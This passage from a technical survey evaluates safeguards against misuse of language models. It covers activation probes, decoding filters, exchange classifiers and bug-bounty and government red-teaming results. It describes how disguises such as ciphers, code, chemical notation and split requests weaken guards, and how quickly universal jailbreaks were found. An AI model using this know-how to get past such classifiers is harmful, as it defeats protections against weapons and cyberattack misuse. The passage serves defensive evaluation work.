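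On two test sets that mix harmful and harmless text, OmniGuard scored 75% and 77% across all 73 languages. Flagging everything would score about 50%, so OmniGuard isn't simply doing that. Verma and colleagues don't report these results for ciphers alone, so OmniGuard's false-positive rate on ciphers is unknown. A version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard scored higher than OmniGuard on ciphers, at 83%, but it may also have flagged more harmless text.

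The model doesn't seem to understand the ciphers well. U was much lower for them than for natural languages. In some languages and ciphers, OmniGuard was fairly accurate even though the underlying model could hardly tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Verma and colleagues present this as a strength, but it could also mean that OmniGuard had learned to flag unfamiliar text.

When trained only on English, OmniGuard was close to 50% accurate on requests in three code formats, no better than guessing on that balanced test. Training on fewer than five examples of a format raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. This suggests that the model's activations already contained useful information about the code, but the classifier had to learn how to use it. Several ordinary guard models scored 90% or more without these added examples, probably because their training data included such attacks.

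That recovery may be partly due to the test's design. The harmful items came from a collection of instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments, so a few examples might have taught the classifier to tell instructions from comments. A fairer test would use harmless instructions in the same code formats.

OmniGuard's clearest advantage is speed. On one set of test prompts, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 for the fastest separate guard and 87 for Llama Guard 3. These times exclude the protected model's processing of the prompt, which happens anyway. The method requires access to that model's activations, so a company can use it on its own model or an open one, but not on a model it reaches only through another company's service.

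### Translating by fixed rules

A simple program can reverse some encodings exactly. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that searches a prompt for text in a standard computer encoding, decodes it and marks the result as decoded before classifying it. Its developers added this step because encoded prompts looked much like harmless ones to their classifier. *DecipherGuard* (2025) puts a decoding step in front of Llama Guard and also trains the guard further.

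Operating system commands can have several readings. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses nine rules to rewrite such commands without running them, keeps every distinct version, checks each one, and acts on the most severe verdict. This makes it harder for one misleading version to hide a dangerous command, but each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless text, checking five versions could wrongly flag up to 0.5%.

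Fixed rules need very little computation, and a developer can test whether they decode correctly. But they work only for formats that someone anticipated, and they can't translate a word problem or a page of dense jargon.

### Looking up a molecule

Fixed rules work well for translating chemical notation, because a parser can convert every way of writing a molecule into one canonical string. The filter can then look up the substance in a database and pass the classifier "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" instead of the same question with ethanol written in notation.

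The canonical form depends on the software. *Where to cut, how deep* (2026), a study of how tokenizers split SMILES, fixes the exact version of its chemistry program for this reason. A filter has to process its list of substances with the same program that it uses on prompts, or identical molecules may not match. The developers also have to decide what counts as the same substance. The menthol string given earlier leaves out handedness, so it wouldn't exactly match a database entry that includes it. Real strings can also describe salts and charged forms. Comparing molecules both with and without these details would catch more matches but also produce some false ones.

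Developers have connected language models to chemical databases since at least 2023. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes a safety assistant that searches PubChem, a public database, by name, synonym, formula or SMILES. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes a chemistry assistant with a similar tool that also reports whether a substance is a known controlled chemical.

The choice of list affects both how many harmless requests a filter blocks and how many dangerous substances it misses. In an example from *ChemToolAgent* (2024), a system looks up a SMILES string, identifies it as paricalcitol, a prescription medicine for people with kidney disease, and correctly reports that the database classes it as hazardous. A filter that blocked every substance with a hazard label would stop pharmacists, students and anyone asking about bleach. A list of controlled weapons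 chemicals would cause far fewer false alarms but would miss dangerous substances that aren't on it.

A correct match identifies only the substance, so the text classifier still has to judge what the user wants to do with it. There seem to be no published figures on how much this kind of lookup improves a safety classifier.

### Asking a model to decode the request

A language model can translate formats that no fixed rule covers. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the protected model restate each prompt as a plain request, without answering it, and gave the restatement to a guard. If the prompt was an image, the model transcribed it first. They also tried having the guard check the undecoded text as well and block the prompt if it flagged either version.

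The study tested five separate guards, which blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain English but 43.4% of the same requests written as code. After the model restated the code as prose, the guards blocked only 18–27%.

Translating code before checking it made detection worse. The restatement was only a sentence or two long and could omit the details that trigger a guard. For example, a program that tells someone when to water each of their ferns might be restated as "Write a reminder program." Decoding worked better for the other disguises, and the guards blocked 61–76% of the decoded requests across nine of them.

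Llama Guard 3 was an exception on code, blocking 94% of harmful requests whether they were written plainly or as code. But it also blocked 61% of harmless requests written as code, up from 10% in plain form. The gap between its block rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from 84 to 33 percentage points, which means much of its apparent strength on code came from flagging the format.

The next table shows results for one of two protected models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. An attack counts as successful if any of eleven disguises gets a harmful answer. Without a guard, attacks succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, and the model refused 26% of harmless ones.

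| Guard | Attack success: guard alone | Decoded | Decoded and rechecked | Harmless refused: guard alone | Decoded | Decoded and rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 47% | 62% |

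The recheck lowered attack success for every guard, while decoding alone had mixed effects. But no combination of guard, protected model and method brought attack success to 40% or lower while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless prompts. Adding transcription and decoding made the system take 1.9 times as long as with the guard alone, and the recheck runs the guard once more.

The table shows attack success and refusal rates under difficult conditions. The attack success rate uses the best of eleven disguises for each request, and a single disguise succeeds about a quarter as often on average. The harmless prompts come from the hardest part of OR-Bench, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

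The increase in refusals may also overstate the problem for technical text, because half of the harmless prompts were images. A text-only guard can't check a request inside an image until the model transcribes it, and transcription also exposes alarming words in harmless images. With WildGuard, decoding raised refusals of harmless images from 17% to 57% but lowered refusals of harmless text from 79% to 68%. Putting text into plain language may therefore reduce false alarms, provided the filter checks only the plain-language version.

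### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Unseen formats | False positives | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on altered examples (Sharma and colleagues) | Over 95% of unfamiliar disguises refused, with no figures by format | 0.38 points more refusals in general traffic, 3.4% of chemistry queries | 23.7% |
| Classifier on the model's activations (Verma and colleagues) | About 50% accuracy on code before it had examples | Unknown for ciphers | Almost none |
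| Decoding by a model, with a recheck (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Can try any format the model reads, but did badly on code | 36–91% of hard harmless prompts refused, partly by the protected model itself | 1.9 times the running time of a guard alone for decoding, plus the recheck |
| Parser and lookup | Only formats with a parser | Depends on the list | Very little |

The figures in each column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the approaches precisely. The 0.38-point figure comes from everyday conversations, while the 36–91% range comes from prompts chosen to cause false alarms. Still, training on altered examples is the only approach here with both high recall on unfamiliar disguises and a small effect on ordinary traffic. But Anthropic built these classifiers from its own Claude models, and a much smaller guard model trained the same way might do worse.

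A parser translates chemical notation better than a language model does. It reads any valid string the same way every time, while even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to name most of the simple molecules in the ChemIQ benchmark.

The filter could add the chemical's name beside the notation instead of replacing it, so the classifier would read "What is the boiling point of CCO (ethanol)?" This keeps the whole original prompt, whereas decoding it to prose can lose details. It also needs only one check, which avoids the extra false alarms from judging two versions separately. The classifier would still need training on both harmful and harmless annotated prompts so that it doesn't learn to treat the annotation itself as a sign of harm.

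## Red-teaming classifiers that read the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's 2025 system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Testers later got past it by splitting requests into pieces, sometimes inside code, and by disguising the answers. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a fix that judges each answer together with its prompt, and they paid people to attack it. Testers found serious weaknesses less often than in the old system, but the counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference.

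### What the answer adds to the prompt

Suppose a model answers, "Use three parts of the first to one part of the second, and shake well." Without the prompt, this could refer to almost anything, but if the prompt mentions olive oil and vinegar, it is clearly a recipe for salad dressing. An output classifier that receives only the answer must either flag all such vague instructions, which would block many recipes, or let them through. An input classifier receives only the prompt, because it runs before the model has written anything.

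An exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, like an input classifier, then scores the conversation again after each batch of tokens the model writes. The system stores its work on the prompt so it doesn't have to process the prompt each time. Scoring the prompt and answer together helps with split requests because the model often combines the pieces in its answer, where the classifier can judge them as a whole.

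Cunningham and colleagues used their existing input classifier in this way without any special training. Context probably helped, but the exchange classifier was also more capable than the old output classifier, because they built it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, which Cunningham and colleagues don't expect to matter much.

Context can't make up for a format the classifier can't interpret, although a prose answer to a question about CCO (ethanol in SMILES notation) would probably mention alcohol. Reading the prompt and answer together helps less if the answer is also in notation, or if someone splits a request across separate conversations. Even having the complete text doesn't guarantee detection, since the guards in *AgentHazard* missed most harmful tasks with all the steps joined.

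### Why two stages cost less than one

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, the arrangement of a cheap first stage and a stronger second one described earlier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share f of traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

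In the first version, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The final version replaced the first-stage model with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The average falls to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

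Moving from the exchange classifier to the first cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but part of that reduction came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which would have cut computation by a factor of 3 without a first stage.

A cascade catches only exchanges that both stages flag. If, hypothetically, the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, overall recall is about 88%. Developers therefore have to set the first stage's threshold low.

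### How the probe scores a growing answer

At each token, the probe takes the protected model's activations from every layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a raw score z, which the probe converts to a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of harm, and higher scores mean a higher chance. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

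One odd word can produce a high score in harmless text, as "killer" might in a review of a chocolate cake. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with m = M.

They use M = 16, but a window of four is enough to show the effect:

| Text | Raw scores | Highest score as a probability | Average score | Average as a probability |
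|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one odd word | −4, −4, 6, −4 | 99.8% | −1.5 | 18% |
| Steadily suspicious | 1, 3, 2, 2 | 95% | 2 | 88% |

The cake review looks more dangerous than the suspicious text if each is judged by its highest score. Averaging each text's scores correctly puts the suspicious text above a 50% threshold and the cake review below it. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

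Smoothing could also weaken a real signal that lasts only a few tokens, and a short piece of notation may be no longer than that. But the model carries information forward, so later tokens may still reflect what the notation meant. Cunningham and colleagues don't report results by format, so the size of this problem is unknown.

### Training the probe to wait for the harm

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even if the first half is harmless. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless gardening question, and only one later turns harmful. A standard loss would push the probe toward a score of 50% on the shared opening, because one of the two conversations is labeled harmful.

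Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores:

L = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

BCE is the same penalty for wrong estimates as in the 2025 output classifier, y is the label, and the sum in the weight's denominator runs over all scored tokens s. The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

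Take an exchange with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so the last token determines almost the entire loss:

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, waiting was correct, and the weighted loss barely penalizes the two low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the high score would have cut off a good answer, and the penalty is almost three times as large as with equal weights.

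In tests, the probe did worst without either change and best with both. It also did best using every layer, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. This fits the earlier finding that signals for different kinds of harm appear at different depths in a model.

### How much the probe adds

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe beat the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a drawback for chemists and biologists that setting thresholds on everyday conversations would not reveal.

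Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two external classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. In Karne's experiments, by contrast, averaging beat the best single classifier for only one of 21 pairs. This may be because Karne's probes used only the prompt, while this probe also uses the answer. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting on the test data, which slightly favors the combination, but equal weights did almost as well.

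Anthropic argues in its announcement of the system that an attacker can trick a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. The rewording experiments are a reason for caution about this claim, because indirect wording alone considerably weakened Gemma's internal harm signal.

Long inputs can also be a problem for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were useful and needed little compute, but those trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Cunningham and colleagues limited their recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens, so their comparison provides little evidence about longer conversations.

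### What the testers found

The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if automated judges gave more than five of the eight answers at least half an unguarded model's score. The largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

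The table includes a rebuilt version of the 2025 system for comparison. The intervals are calculated here from the published counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
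| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

A Poisson distribution describes how many rare events to expect when each of many tries has the same small chance of producing one. For the final system, the upper end of the interval is the rate at which testers would find no more than one vulnerability only 2.5% of the time. The expected count μ at that rate solves

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025,

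which gives μ = 5.57. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 per million. The lower end is the rate at which they would find at least one only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 and μ = 0.025, or about 0.1 per million.

All four intervals overlap, and a single true rate anywhere from about 10 to 20 per million would fit every result. Two rates can still differ when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. The old system and the exchange classifier received 921,000 queries between them, of which 695,000 went to the old system. If both had the same true rate, the old system would have at least 13 of their 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. Anthropic's claim that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half therefore accurately describes the counts, but the counts are weak evidence of a real improvement of that size.

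Combining the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of improvement. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If nothing had improved, a difference this large in their favor would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The new approach probably helps, but we can't rank the three newer systems from these counts. Even if the final system were no better than the two-stage cascade, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time.

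Even these calculations somewhat understate the uncertainty because they treat queries as independent. One skilled tester can find several related weaknesses, and a long search may end in a single success. The campaigns also differed. Before testing the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and scoring guides for practice, and raised the largest reward. These changes probably made the testing tougher. The researchers also gave testers free access, which may have encouraged low-effort queries and so lowered the rate per query.

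Attack times are also hard to compare. The one vulnerability in the final system took a tester 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest discovery in any other system. But the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, and testers reported their own hours.

### Universal jailbreaks and experts outside the bounty

Four of the 13 attacks on the old system got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier got the same result, after 100 hours. Testers in the bounty program found no such attack on either later system.

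This is encouraging, but the final system's test was fairly small. At the old system's rate, a test of 198,000 queries would find 1.14 such attacks on average, so even the old system would have had a 32% chance (e^(−1.14)) of passing with none found.

Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, which is a stronger reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote, adding that it took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore apply only to the people who took part, and a well-funded group might do better. The footnote doesn't cover the final system, for which Anthropic reported no known universal jailbreak in January 2026.

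By May, an automated attack had got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past a deployed Anthropic classifier, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier guarded, according to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The test used the classifier to score each exchange, so it doesn't show whether other defenses, such as monitoring accounts for unusual activity, would have stopped the search for the attack.

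During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifier could work as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the complete system, since even a perfect classifier gives no protection if the software doesn't act on its output.

### Refusals and cost

The newer systems need much less computation than the old system. The table shows how much each one needs as a percentage of the old system's computation, and the share of real traffic it refused or would have refused.

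| System | Computation | Traffic refused | Refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 500 |

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one. A rebuilt version of the original refused 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from changes already in that version, and the final system's rate is about a third lower. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems immediately before it. The figures come from different periods, and real traffic varies, so small differences between them may mean little.

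The final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. At that price, a developer can afford to monitor every conversation, including the many without notation or code.

### How much ability a disguise costs

A disguise that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, but 32.3% under one kind of disguise and 49% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the first disguise removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

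Losses like these limit an attacker whose project needs many correct steps. Suppose, very roughly, that a project has five independent steps and the model gets each one right as often as it answers these questions correctly. The model would complete all five 22% of the time without a disguise, 2.8% of the time under the milder disguise and 0.35% under the other. A person with the expertise to check each step would do better, but would also need the model less.

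The gap between 32.3% and 49% is a concern because attackers can choose the disguise that causes less loss. Since losses vary, developers can't count on them as an extra layer of protection. The most important disguise is the one that gets past the classifier with the smallest loss, and the two in this test may not come close to it. The test also leaves out the disguises that exchange classifiers are best placed to catch, those whose answers can be understood only alongside the prompt.

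Nikolić and colleagues found in 2025 that jailbreaks reduced the performance of more capable models about as much as that of weaker ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* instead found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. With that much time, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still had a higher average score on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better help by sending a disguised request to a new model than by sending an undisguised one to an older model.

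Much of the difference came from decoding. Haiku 4.5 often couldn't read the more complicated disguises, while stronger models could. As models get better at decoding, they therefore tend to lose less ability when answering disguised requests, and technical formats become more dangerous.

Models still lost some performance on harder tasks. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five benchmarks, and by 12.0% on the one that requires the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task with tools, the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell by 40%. Practical projects may be more like that task than like quiz questions, so disguising requests could still hinder attackers, but the evidence is limited.

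The automated attack that got past the deployed classifier lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't cause larger drops, so there was no sign that better evasion has to make a model less useful.

### Later tests by developers and governments

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had found jailbreaks for every system it tested. But *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, and UKTN (2025) describes the improvement AISI measured as roughly 40-fold. Davies also reported that more capable models were hardly more resistant to jailbreaks. AISI attributed the large differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses (Transformer, *AI is making dangerous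 lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*).

In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system with some of the same features as Anthropic's. Classifiers monitor the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other software looks for unsafe patterns across conversations, which could help detect harmful requests split up so that they can't be recognized from any single exchange. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It says the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity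 as earlier ones. Some of the extra blocked activity is harmless, so this figure doesn't measure recall. According to Forkast, AISI found universal jailbreaks for Sol too, and they worked on long tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws.

These tests mostly concern cybersecurity and don't separate technical formats from other disguises. Cyber safeguards may also be harder to get right, because a defender looking for a flaw in a company's software asks much the same questions as an attacker.

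In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about new ones. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

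That judgment requires measuring the severity of vulnerabilities, not just counting them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. On this scale, a disguise that ruins the model's answers would score low even if it always got past the classifier.

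When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to a weaker model, so the user usually still gets an answer. This limits the harm from false alarms, and it let Anthropic launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained it, which cut these blocks by about 85%. Professional questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no recall figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of them.
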